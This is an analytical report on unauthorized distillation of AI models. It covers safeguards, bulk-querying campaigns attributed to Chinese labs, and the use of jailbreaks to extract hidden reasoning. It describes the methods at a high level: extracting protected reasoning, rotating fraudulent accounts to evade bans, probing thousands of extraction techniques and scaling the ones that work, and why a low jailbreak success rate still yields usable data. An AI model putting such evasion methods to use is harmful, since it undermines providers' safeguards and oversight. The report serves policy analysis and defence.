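# Jailbreaks, bulk querying and the loss of safeguards in copied AI models

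## How a deployed model is protected and how it can be copied

Distillation trains one AI model on the output of another. A developer sends prompts to a capable model, the teacher, collects its answers, and trains a second model, the student, to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. An outsider can do it too, with only a paying customer's access. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories that were collecting training material.

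Claude and its rivals refuse many harmful requests. A copy of such a model (the "student") learns by imitating the original (the "teacher"), but the developers of these models say that the student does not refuse everything its teacher refuses. The explanation may lie in where refusals come from and what a copier gets to train on.

### From text predictor to a model that refuses

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the two phases of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text, including much of the public internet. The result is a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since both kinds of text occur on the web.

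Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model prompts paired with good answers and train it to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning when the aim is instruction following). They also give it hard problems and reward successful attempts. Post-training also includes refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) names two common methods for refusal training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimization also uses such comparisons, but without first building a separate model to score answers.

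Refusal training comes late in a model's training, and it mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge without reliably erasing it. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its training or filters are meant to prevent, are good evidence of this, because a jailbreak can only draw out an answer the model is still able to give. Ability and refusal can therefore be separated in principle, and a training process could pass on one without the other.

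### Safeguards around the model

All large providers use other protections besides refusals. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI trains its models to refuse, blocks outputs, controls access and monitors use, and it planned to limit access to its latest models for security work to a group of known partners. Most of these measures are systems separate from the model that stand between it and the customer.

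An external filter is a classifier, usually a smaller model, that checks prompts or answers and blocks some of them. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic described several biology researchers who had used Claude from places where the company does not offer it. Its filters limited one of them to its weakest class of models. The filters allowed other work by design, because the same research could serve medicine or do harm, and the text did not show which the researcher intended. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot judge such cases alone, and that the provider also has to know something about the person or institution asking.

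Account checks provide some of that knowledge. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that fail to give it. Monitoring covers many requests at once. As Anthropic pointed out in February, a prompt asking for careful data analysis is unremarkable by itself, but it stands out when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

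The table sets these safeguards against the position of a copier who sees only the answers.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Could the copier reproduce it from answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the model's own parameters | Partly. A refusal is an answer, so the copier can collect refusals and train on them |
| External filter | In a separate classifier before or after the model | No. A blocked request shows that a filter exists, and little about how it decides |
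| Account and identity checks | At sign-up, payment and continued access | No. They concern the customer, and the answers contain nothing about them |
| Monitoring | In the provider's records of many requests and accounts | No. The copier sees only its own traffic |
| Bans | In the provider's control of its service | No. A ban ends access to the teacher and has no counterpart in the student |

A copier can build its own filters, independent of the teacher's, and a company that sells access to its student has ordinary commercial reasons to do so. But the company could not enforce those filters if it released the student as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change, because each user would then run the model on equipment the company does not control.

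### What the student trains on

How much a student model can take from its teacher depends first on access. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, contrasts distillation inside a company with covert distillation. A company's own engineers can use the teacher's internal activations or the probability it assigns to every possible next word. An outsider usually has only the finished text.

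With finished text, the standard procedure is supervised fine-tuning on the collected pairs. Suppose the copier holds *N* pairs, each consisting of a prompt *x* and the teacher's answer *y*, and each answer is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training then minimizes this quantity, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

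Here $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, $T_i$ for the number of tokens in answer *i*, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the student assigns it 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss, which it can do only by making the teacher's wording more probable.

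The sum includes only the collected pairs, so prompts the copier never sent and answers the copier threw away contribute nothing to it. If someone collects a hundred thousand solutions to programming problems, the loss contains no harmful requests or refusals. The teacher's refusal training therefore has no direct effect on the student, however well the teacher behaves on dangerous subjects.

A copier can include refusals in the training data. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by training three small open-weight models on about 28,000 safety-related prompts, with refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini as the answers. The training made the models less safe, so even a dataset full of refusals doesn't guarantee that a copy will have safeguards. A copier who wants programming skill also has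 little reason to assemble such a dataset, because harmful prompts cost money, risk detection by filters and monitors, and produce refusals that contain no programming.

The formula specifies what the training rewards, but not how the student will behave on prompts outside the data. The student uses the same parameters for everything, so each adjustment that makes a programming answer more probable can also shift its response to a request for help with a crime. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* cites 2025 work on a strange shift called subliminal learning, in which students picked up traits of a specially modified teacher from data unrelated to those traits. A missing term in the loss is a reason to expect refusals not to carry over, but only experiments can show whether they do.

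A student that starts as a base model has no refusal training to lose, whereas one that has already been through post-training starts with its own refusals. The copier may also add more afterwards. If the finished model refuses politely, it might have learned this from its teacher, kept it from its earlier post-training, or acquired it in a final round of training unrelated to the teacher. Besides imitation, CNAS lists cleaning training data and grading the student's own attempts as uses for a teacher. With grading, the student trains on a score and may never be trained on the teacher's wording.

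### What the copier takes

In a memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of using jailbreaks to "expose proprietary information" in American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the cases that the companies have published, the operators were after two things other than the stolen documents this phrase suggests.

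One target of copying is the model's abilities, usually programming, data analysis, logical reasoning and the use of software tools over many steps, according to Anthropic. These abilities are not secret in the ordinary sense, since every customer sees them at work, but providers object to the use of the model's answers to train a rival. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described this as a breach of the companies' terms of service, which makes it a violation of contract.

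Current models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Providers withhold this protected reasoning and often show users only a reasoning summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the full reasoning can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially valuable for training another model. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports OpenAI's concern that someone could train a model on extracted reasoning without preserving the safeguards that apply to the original model's visible output.

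None of this requires a break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators of one campaign in the summer of 2026 got the protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. Stealing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, is a different act with a different result. American companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights, but, as CNAS notes, distillation bypasses those defences because it does not require access to the weights.

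The difference matters for safeguards. A thief who takes the weights gets the original model, including its trained refusals, and leaves behind only the filters and account checks. Anyone who holds the weights can then try to remove the refusals too. Someone who copies a model by querying it gets a different model that approximates the original. The copy is imperfect even in what the copier wanted to reproduce. In a passage that Asia Times quoted, Kratsios wrote that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

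Unauthorized distillation is distillation that breaks the terms set by the teacher model's owner, usually covertly and on a large scale. Companies call it illicit or adversarial. The line between authorized and unauthorized use is not always clear. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, calls distillation an industry-standard technique and its use through closed commercial services a long-standing grey area. His own institute's models drew on a mix of open and closed teachers. A student trained with permission can fail to learn its teacher's refusals just as easily as one trained without it, though its developer is better placed to notice the missing refusals and restore them.

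### The claim to be tested

Developers' claims that copied models lose their safeguards grew stronger over 2026. In February, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. By September, it was saying that its safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorized laboratory distils its models. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives in February that safeguards are often lost when someone copies capabilities, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Its later post on adversarial distillation warns that a second model can learn frontier capabilities "without inheriting the safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum says that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but have learned "little, if any" of their source's safety training.

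Kratsios went further, alleging in his memo that the campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). This allegation of intent needs its own evidence, since refusals can be missing from a copy either because someone removed them or because nobody ever added them.

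These statements come from companies with a commercial interest in stopping the practice, their industry body, and a government that sides with them. They may be right, but they offer little evidence on this point. Anthropic's February post documents the collection of answers in detail but includes no test of what any copy refuses. *DART*, a 2026 study of how to train models to judge when differences between demographic groups matter, provides some outside support. It found that its student model gained the teacher's reasoning skill, while safety properties "did not transfer automatically". *DART* suggests that distillation passes on explicit task knowledge and loses implicit constraints, but presents this only as a hypothesis for others to check.

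The claim is true almost by definition for safeguards outside the model, because copying a model's answers does not copy its filters or identity checks. Three questions remain open about refusals and the abilities they are supposed to hold back, and they need different experiments.

- Do refusals transfer? The test is whether a student with no refusal training of its own starts to decline harmful requests after training on the teacher's answers, and how far this depends on whether refusals were among them.
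- Do existing refusals weaken? Here the student already declines harmful requests, and the experimenter measures how often it still does so after training on copied answers, including entirely harmless ones.
- Do dangerous abilities transfer without the refusals? Anthropic says that its own research found a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that holds up, a provider that blocks every dangerous answer could still be teaching a student much of what it needs.

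## How bulk querying campaigns collect a model's answers

What collectors ask for and what they keep determine whether a copier's training data contains any of the teacher's refusals. Most of the public evidence on this comes from the companies whose models were queried. Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies in two accounts, one published in February 2026 and a longer one in September. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar attempts against Google's Gemini models.

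### Getting access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's answers usually goes through a proxy service, also called a "transfer station". These services are resellers that pass users' requests to a model through accounts they control. According to Anthropic, they open thousands of accounts under false identities and pay with fake or stolen cards. They also use stolen API keys, the credentials that a legitimate customer's software uses to access the model.

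In February, Anthropic described a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network spread requests across Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms, and mixed the laboratories' traffic with that of unrelated customers. Banning one account does little to stop such a network because another replaces it. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models, used one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

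AI laboratories share this market with many other customers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), drawing on a profile of the market by Zilan Qian, lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the buyers. Separate suppliers provide the accounts, the foreign phone numbers and the means to pay in local currency. Some agents travel to low-income countries to recruit people who will pass an identity check in person. Resellers can charge as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, partly because they collect free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several users, and sell records of their customers' conversations to model makers. Some cheat by charging for a leading model but sending the requests to a cheaper one.

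The US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI reported in a joint advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), that Chinese companies also reach American models through cloud providers and through aggregators that hide who is asking. The companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. It also checks the quality of the answers, which the agencies explain as a way to detect when a provider is deliberately degrading them. The same check would presumably catch a reseller that substituted a cheaper model.

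### What the prompts ask for

The collectors want either answers good enough to train on or large numbers of new tasks for the student to practise on, according to Anthropic. Such practice is reinforcement learning, which rewards the student's successful attempts. Each of the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February concentrated on a few abilities:

- MiniMax sought programming and the use of software tools over many steps.
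- Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, wanted those too, along with data analysis, computer vision and the operation of a computer by an AI agent.
- DeepSeek wanted reasoning on a wide range of tasks, and it also used Claude as a grader. It supplied marking criteria and had Claude score answers against them, which provides the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

Collectors switch quickly to newer versions of the model they are copying. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

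Google's main example is a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts on a wide variety of tasks. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes that the operators wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and tried to make the model write out reasoning that it normally only summarizes. Google says that its systems recognized the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of what the operators obtained. To extract protected reasoning, operators have to manipulate the model in some way, as in the campaign against OpenAI in July 2026, but they can simply ask for a working program.

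Very little of this material is harmful. Claude has no reason to refuse to fix a bug or mark a set of answers, so these campaigns would have collected few refusals.

Part of DeepSeek's campaign did concern what a model should decline to discuss. Anthropic saw requests for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, and thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer away from such topics. A developer copying a model can evidently collect examples of restraint when it wants them, and can choose which kinds to collect.

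Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, is the exception in showing interest in hazardous abilities. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers used public datasets of software vulnerabilities to build capture-the-flag challenges, which are computer security puzzles. According to Anthropic, they then collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Zhipu had first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after Fable's stronger cyber safeguards degraded the results. Its employees chose the other two models expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

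The puzzles themselves are ambiguous evidence of intent, since people who defend computer systems train on them as well.

### From answers to a training set

Raw answers need processing before anyone can train a model on them. Alibaba saved Claude's transcripts and converted them into pairs for supervised fine-tuning, and Anthropic says they helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Zhipu sent the reasoning it had collected back through Claude for cleaning. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges through this cleaning system over ten days in June. It attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period, most of them for cleaning. Zhipu also had Claude score and filter training data, write tasks and supply solutions.

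Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, used Claude in a similar way. It had Claude reconstruct the software environments of saved programming sessions so that Xiaomi could reuse the tasks. Claude also tidied long conversations, judged the quality of some answers, and invented whole dialogues, writing both the developer's part and the model's.

Grading and filtering probably remove many of the refusals a campaign collects. A grader that keeps only programs that run or correct solutions would discard refusals along with wrong answers. Anthropic does not report how any of these companies treated refusals, so this is an inference from the purpose of the grading.

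Chinese documents confirm the general practice independently of the American companies. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government records. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with a smaller OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can reuse a good answer from one expensive query without going back to the original model.

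### Conversations bought and relayed

A copier can also get a teacher's answers without writing any prompts, for example by buying them. Resellers and other intermediaries can record their users' conversations with Claude, often without the users' knowledge, and sell the records. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had bought such transcripts from data vendors for training. Uren calls these logs "a happy by-product" of a market that would exist without them.

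MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax created the service to harvest conversations. That is plausible, but reselling American models in China is also profitable in itself.

The other way to collect answers is to pass on requests from one's own customers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, using a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. It saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted training data from them. DeepSeek relayed requests from selected customers who were using its models inside other companies' programming tools.

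Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed the saved conversations to Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to attract developers whose sessions it could use. The evidence is that most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending.

Relaying exposes the data of customers who never agreed to have it forwarded. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had forwarded live credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic also found surveillance data on one person, which a Moonshot user, probably linked to the Chinese military, had meant for Kimi.

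Conversations with ordinary users give a copier real tasks that are more varied than its own staff could easily write. They are also harder for a provider to recognize as training material, because thousands of different people wrote the prompts, which lack the repetition of a scripted campaign. They may contain more refusals, because some users ask for things Claude declines to do. Anthropic gives no figures for this, and a buyer could filter out the refusals before training.

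### What the counts measure

The table gives Anthropic's counts from February and September. The February counts total more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
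| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | None |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given | None |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for roughly four fifths of that. The companies are hard to compare because their counts cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek reached it in two weeks, while Moonshot took up to three months.

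In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports. This figure is best understood as an earlier, partial count of the same campaign as the September count of 151 million. If that count starts on 1 May, it covers 36 of the letter's 45 days, so adding the two figures would count many exchanges twice.

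The account numbers are harder to reconcile because Anthropic gave no total in September to compare with the letter's 25,000. It mentioned nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool and more than 3,500 in use when traffic peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day.

These counts come from Anthropic, the accuser, which has an interest in how Congress responds to them. Its letter asked Congress to penalize the Chinese laboratories and close loopholes in the controls on advanced chips, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). That interest does not make the counts wrong, but no outsider has published a check of them.

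Even accurate counts of exchanges would not show how much a student model learned. If an exchange is one request and its response, an AI agent that takes fifty steps to repair a program produces fifty exchanges from a single task. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean material it already had. A small number of examples can also be enough for a useful effect. The Shanghai researchers considered 10,750 worth training on, less than 0.01% of Alibaba's count. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its September report gives no numbers for those experiments.

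Opinions differ on how much Chinese models owe to copying. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The more cautious Reuters review carried by NDTV describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems, which cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Exchange counts cannot settle the question because they don't measure what share of a model's training data came from American models or how the same model performs without that data.

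### Connecting an account to a laboratory

When a laboratory uses a reseller, the name on the account does not identify the laboratory. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence by matching internet addresses, examining request metadata, and looking for shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans.

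These are sensible methods, and a match with named employees would be strong evidence. But for the distillation cases, Anthropic has published only the types of evidence, not the addresses, metadata or records of requests. Its September report gave more detail about some other cases, such as a network of deceptive dating apps, for which it listed internet domains and a network address that other investigators could look up. Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding the details, since publishing them could reveal customers' data or show the operators how they were caught, but outsiders have to take the attributions largely on trust.

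When laboratories share resellers, investigators can attribute requests to the wrong laboratory. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account that clearly served one laboratory may have served others too. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering, such as building its internal systems for model development, and investigators have to separate that work from the collection of training data.

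The government's advisory partly supports Anthropic's findings. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, all of which Anthropic also accuses, and adds StepFun. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the activity dates back to at least late 2024, that it also targeted models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. How far this confirms Anthropic's findings depends on whether the agencies had their own sources or relied on what the targeted companies gave them. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes the attempts on Gemini to researchers and private companies around the world but doesn't name any of them.

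In July, the White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Fable to create its Kimi K3 model, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's September report does not support this allegation. It describes campaigns against Anthropic's Opus models, and the only company it describes as trying to copy Fable is Zhipu. The White House may have had information that is not in the report.

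### What the accused answer

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter, Euronext noted. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to Bloomberg, which covered the dispute in *China 'willing' to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). Silence is weak evidence either way, particularly from companies facing possible sanctions.

The Chinese government has replied at length. It first responded directly on 27 July, to the accusation against Moonshot. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce objected that the American claims lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal backing. It also pointed to the very short interval between the releases of American and Chinese models, implying that there was too little time to copy.

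The argument about timing is somewhat persuasive for Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July, only about two weeks after the US government lifted its export controls on Fable at the end of June, as Uren recounts. The argument is less persuasive against the accusations in general, because a campaign can run for months against older models and, if Anthropic is right, MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new one.

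After the September advisory, the ministry again called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry calling distillation "a common practice" that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* includes a stronger reply from the embassy in Washington, which called the American statements a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry.

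The ministry argues both that the accusations are baseless and that everyone does this. Both could be true, since distillation may be common even if these companies did not do what Anthropic describes. But saying that everyone does it does not answer the allegations about fraudulent accounts and secretly forwarded customer requests. The comparison with American companies also leaves out whether the developer gave permission. The ministry itself describes Chinese open-source models as available to companies everywhere, whereas Anthropic forbids both this access to its models and this use of them.

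The charge of a double standard is stronger when it concerns how American companies obtained their own training data. Music Business Worldwide points out that music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, and that Anthropic is defending this as fair use. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leaders. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself less than three months later. This criticism concerns whether Anthropic is entitled to complain, and does not settle whether the campaigns took place.

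Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but told their American counterparts they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official's account in NDTV. They made no concrete commitments.

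## What jailbreaks add to bulk querying

Claude has no reason to refuse a request to repair a program, so a copier who wants the repaired program needs accounts and money but no jailbreak. The same is true of most requests in the disclosed campaigns. Any customer may also ask for an explanation, as the data-analysis prompt that Anthropic described in February did when it asked for "complete and transparent reasoning". The model responds with an explanation written for the reader, which may not match the reasoning it did beforehand.

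A jailbreak can add two things to a collection of ordinary answers: the teacher's protected reasoning, and answers to requests that the teacher would otherwise have refused. Protected reasoning about a programming problem gives the student more to learn from, but it is no more likely than the program itself to contain a refusal. Answers that the teacher should have refused directly weaken refusals, because training on examples of compliance with harmful requests makes the student more likely to comply.

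### Why reasoning is worth extracting

Providers hide their models' reasoning partly to protect their investment. Anthropic withholds Claude's raw reasoning to make unauthorized distillation harder, and says that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training.

The teacher's working is richer training data than its answer because every token of the teacher's text adds a term to the student's loss. Suppose the teacher takes 1,500 tokens of working to reach a three-digit answer to a mathematics problem. If the copier has only the number, the student trains on a few tokens at most, and it could learn to produce them in many ways, including by memorizing them. With the working, the student also trains on the choice of method, the intermediate results, the check that exposed a mistake, and the second attempt. Steps like these recur in other problems, where the number is useless. A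 reasoning summary falls in between, since it may name the method but leaves out most of the steps.

The teacher's developer trained the model to produce those steps in post-training, by rewarding it for solving difficult problems. As CNAS explains, a stronger model solves more of the problems, so it learns from harder examples and develops better strategies. A copier who has the finished reasoning can skip much of this training.

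Anthropic argues that captured reasoning improves a student model on subjects well beyond those in the collected prompts, because nearly every task uses general reasoning. This is plausible, but only experiments can show how much the exact reasoning improves a particular ability, such as cyber work.

Final answers are still somewhat useful without the reasoning. A copier can have its student model attempt a problem many times and use the teacher's answer to decide which attempts to reward. But the student has to work out the reasoning itself, which takes more computing power, and it learns nothing from problems it never solves.

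### What the disclosed campaigns were after

The campaigns that companies have disclosed used jailbreaks to extract models' reasoning. In February the Frontier Model Forum ranked the extraction of reasoning among the most urgent forms of unauthorized distillation. Anthropic reported the same month that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.

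By September, Anthropic was describing four companies that had done this:

- Alibaba wanted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Its system added the same instruction to every request, so a manipulation of this kind accompanied even routine programming tasks.
- Moonshot extracted the reasoning behind at least some of the answers it had relayed to its own customers, and collected more by other means.
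- DeepSeek obtained reasoning from Opus models that Claude would normally have shown only as a summary.
- Zhipu recorded the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 over ten days, rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts.

Alibaba's case only partly fits the idea that copiers rarely need jailbreaks. Alibaba didn't need one to get programming answers, but it also wanted the reasoning behind them and tried to get both from the same request. Anthropic does not say how many of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges went through this system, so outsiders can't tell what share of bulk querying involves a jailbreak.

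None of these accounts describes a laboratory using jailbreaks to collect large numbers of answers to harmful requests. Zhipu came closest with its computer security puzzles, but it gave up on Fable and switched to models with weaker safeguards, which was evidently easier than overcoming Fable's.

In its April memo, the White House accused operators of using jailbreaks to expose "proprietary information", which also sounds much more like hidden reasoning than dangerous answers.

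A laboratory that wants a good programming model has little use for either dangerous answers or refusals. Even if it wanted a student that complied with harmful requests, it would not necessarily need examples from the teacher, since a student with no refusal training may comply anyway. Still, the public record is selective. Anthropic says it published only a small sample of the techniques it saw, and a company might well not disclose a campaign that extracted dangerous material from its models.

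### Why a low success rate can be enough

Developers usually judge a jailbreak by how often it works. A low success rate is reassuring if they are worried about a single person who wants one forbidden answer, but much less so if they are worried about someone trying to copy the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to extract something from a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. In general, $n$ attempts with success rate $p$ produce $np$ successes on average, and the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$.

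| Attempts (invented example) | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | About 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | About 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically certain | 10,000 |

If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, someone who tries it ten times will usually get nothing. A copier who tries it a million times will get about 10,000 usable records, close to the 10,750 examples that the Shanghai researchers used to train a Qwen model further. The 990,000 failures cost money and may expose accounts, but the copier can delete them before training. Unlike someone who needs an answer to one particular question, a copier can often use whichever records come back.

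If a provider cut the success rate to 0.1 percent, this copier would get 1,000 records, or would need ten times as many attempts to get the same number. That is a real gain for the provider, especially if the extra attempts make the campaign easier to detect.

The example is too simple in one respect, because real attempts are not independent. A technique that has worked once will probably work again until the provider changes something, so a copier can test many techniques on a small scale and then repeat the good ones. Anthropic caught a laboratory it does not name doing this. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority. The laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

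Anthropic gives no success rate for either stage, and the average success rate over a test can be misleading. If, hypothetically, 12 of 12,000 techniques had worked, the average would have been 0.1 percent. A campaign that used only those 12 could have succeeded far more often, perhaps most of the time, until Anthropic noticed. The number of techniques that still work and how long they keep working would be better measures of the danger than the average.

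A copier also has to tell whether a jailbreak has worked. A refusal is an obvious failure, but text that looks like the model's hidden reasoning could be either the original or a plausible reconstruction that the model produced to satisfy the request. A copier without the original has no direct way to check. This is less of an obstacle because reconstructed reasoning may still be useful training data if it leads to the right answer.

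### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI traced the activity it disclosed in September back to 1 July 2026. The Tribune reports that the volume was low at first and then rose sharply. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. It investigated further and found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it had fully disrupted by 28 July.

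Sixteen thousand requests is small compared with Alibaba's peak of almost 3 million exchanges a day with Claude. It averages about four requests per user over two days, fewer than many ordinary customers would send in an hour, so counting each account's requests would have revealed little.

How much the operators obtained is unknown. OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI did not publish a success rate or name the models involved. Its figures are compatible with 1 percent of the requests on those two days having worked, which would have given the operators 160 records, or with most having worked, which would have given them enough for a training set about as large as the one from Shanghai.

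OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. It does not say how many users were linked to Moonshot, so it would be wrong to attribute all 16,000 requests to the company. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI's post contains no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. When asked, OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Outsiders therefore have less information for judging the attribution than in Anthropic's February cases, where Anthropic at least listed the kinds of evidence it had used.

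### Did extracted reasoning reach Kimi K3?

If Moonshot trained a model on extracted reasoning, the model might show signs of it. The obvious candidate is Kimi K3, the subject of the White House's accusation in July. Moonshot denied that K3 was a product of distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the accusation lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

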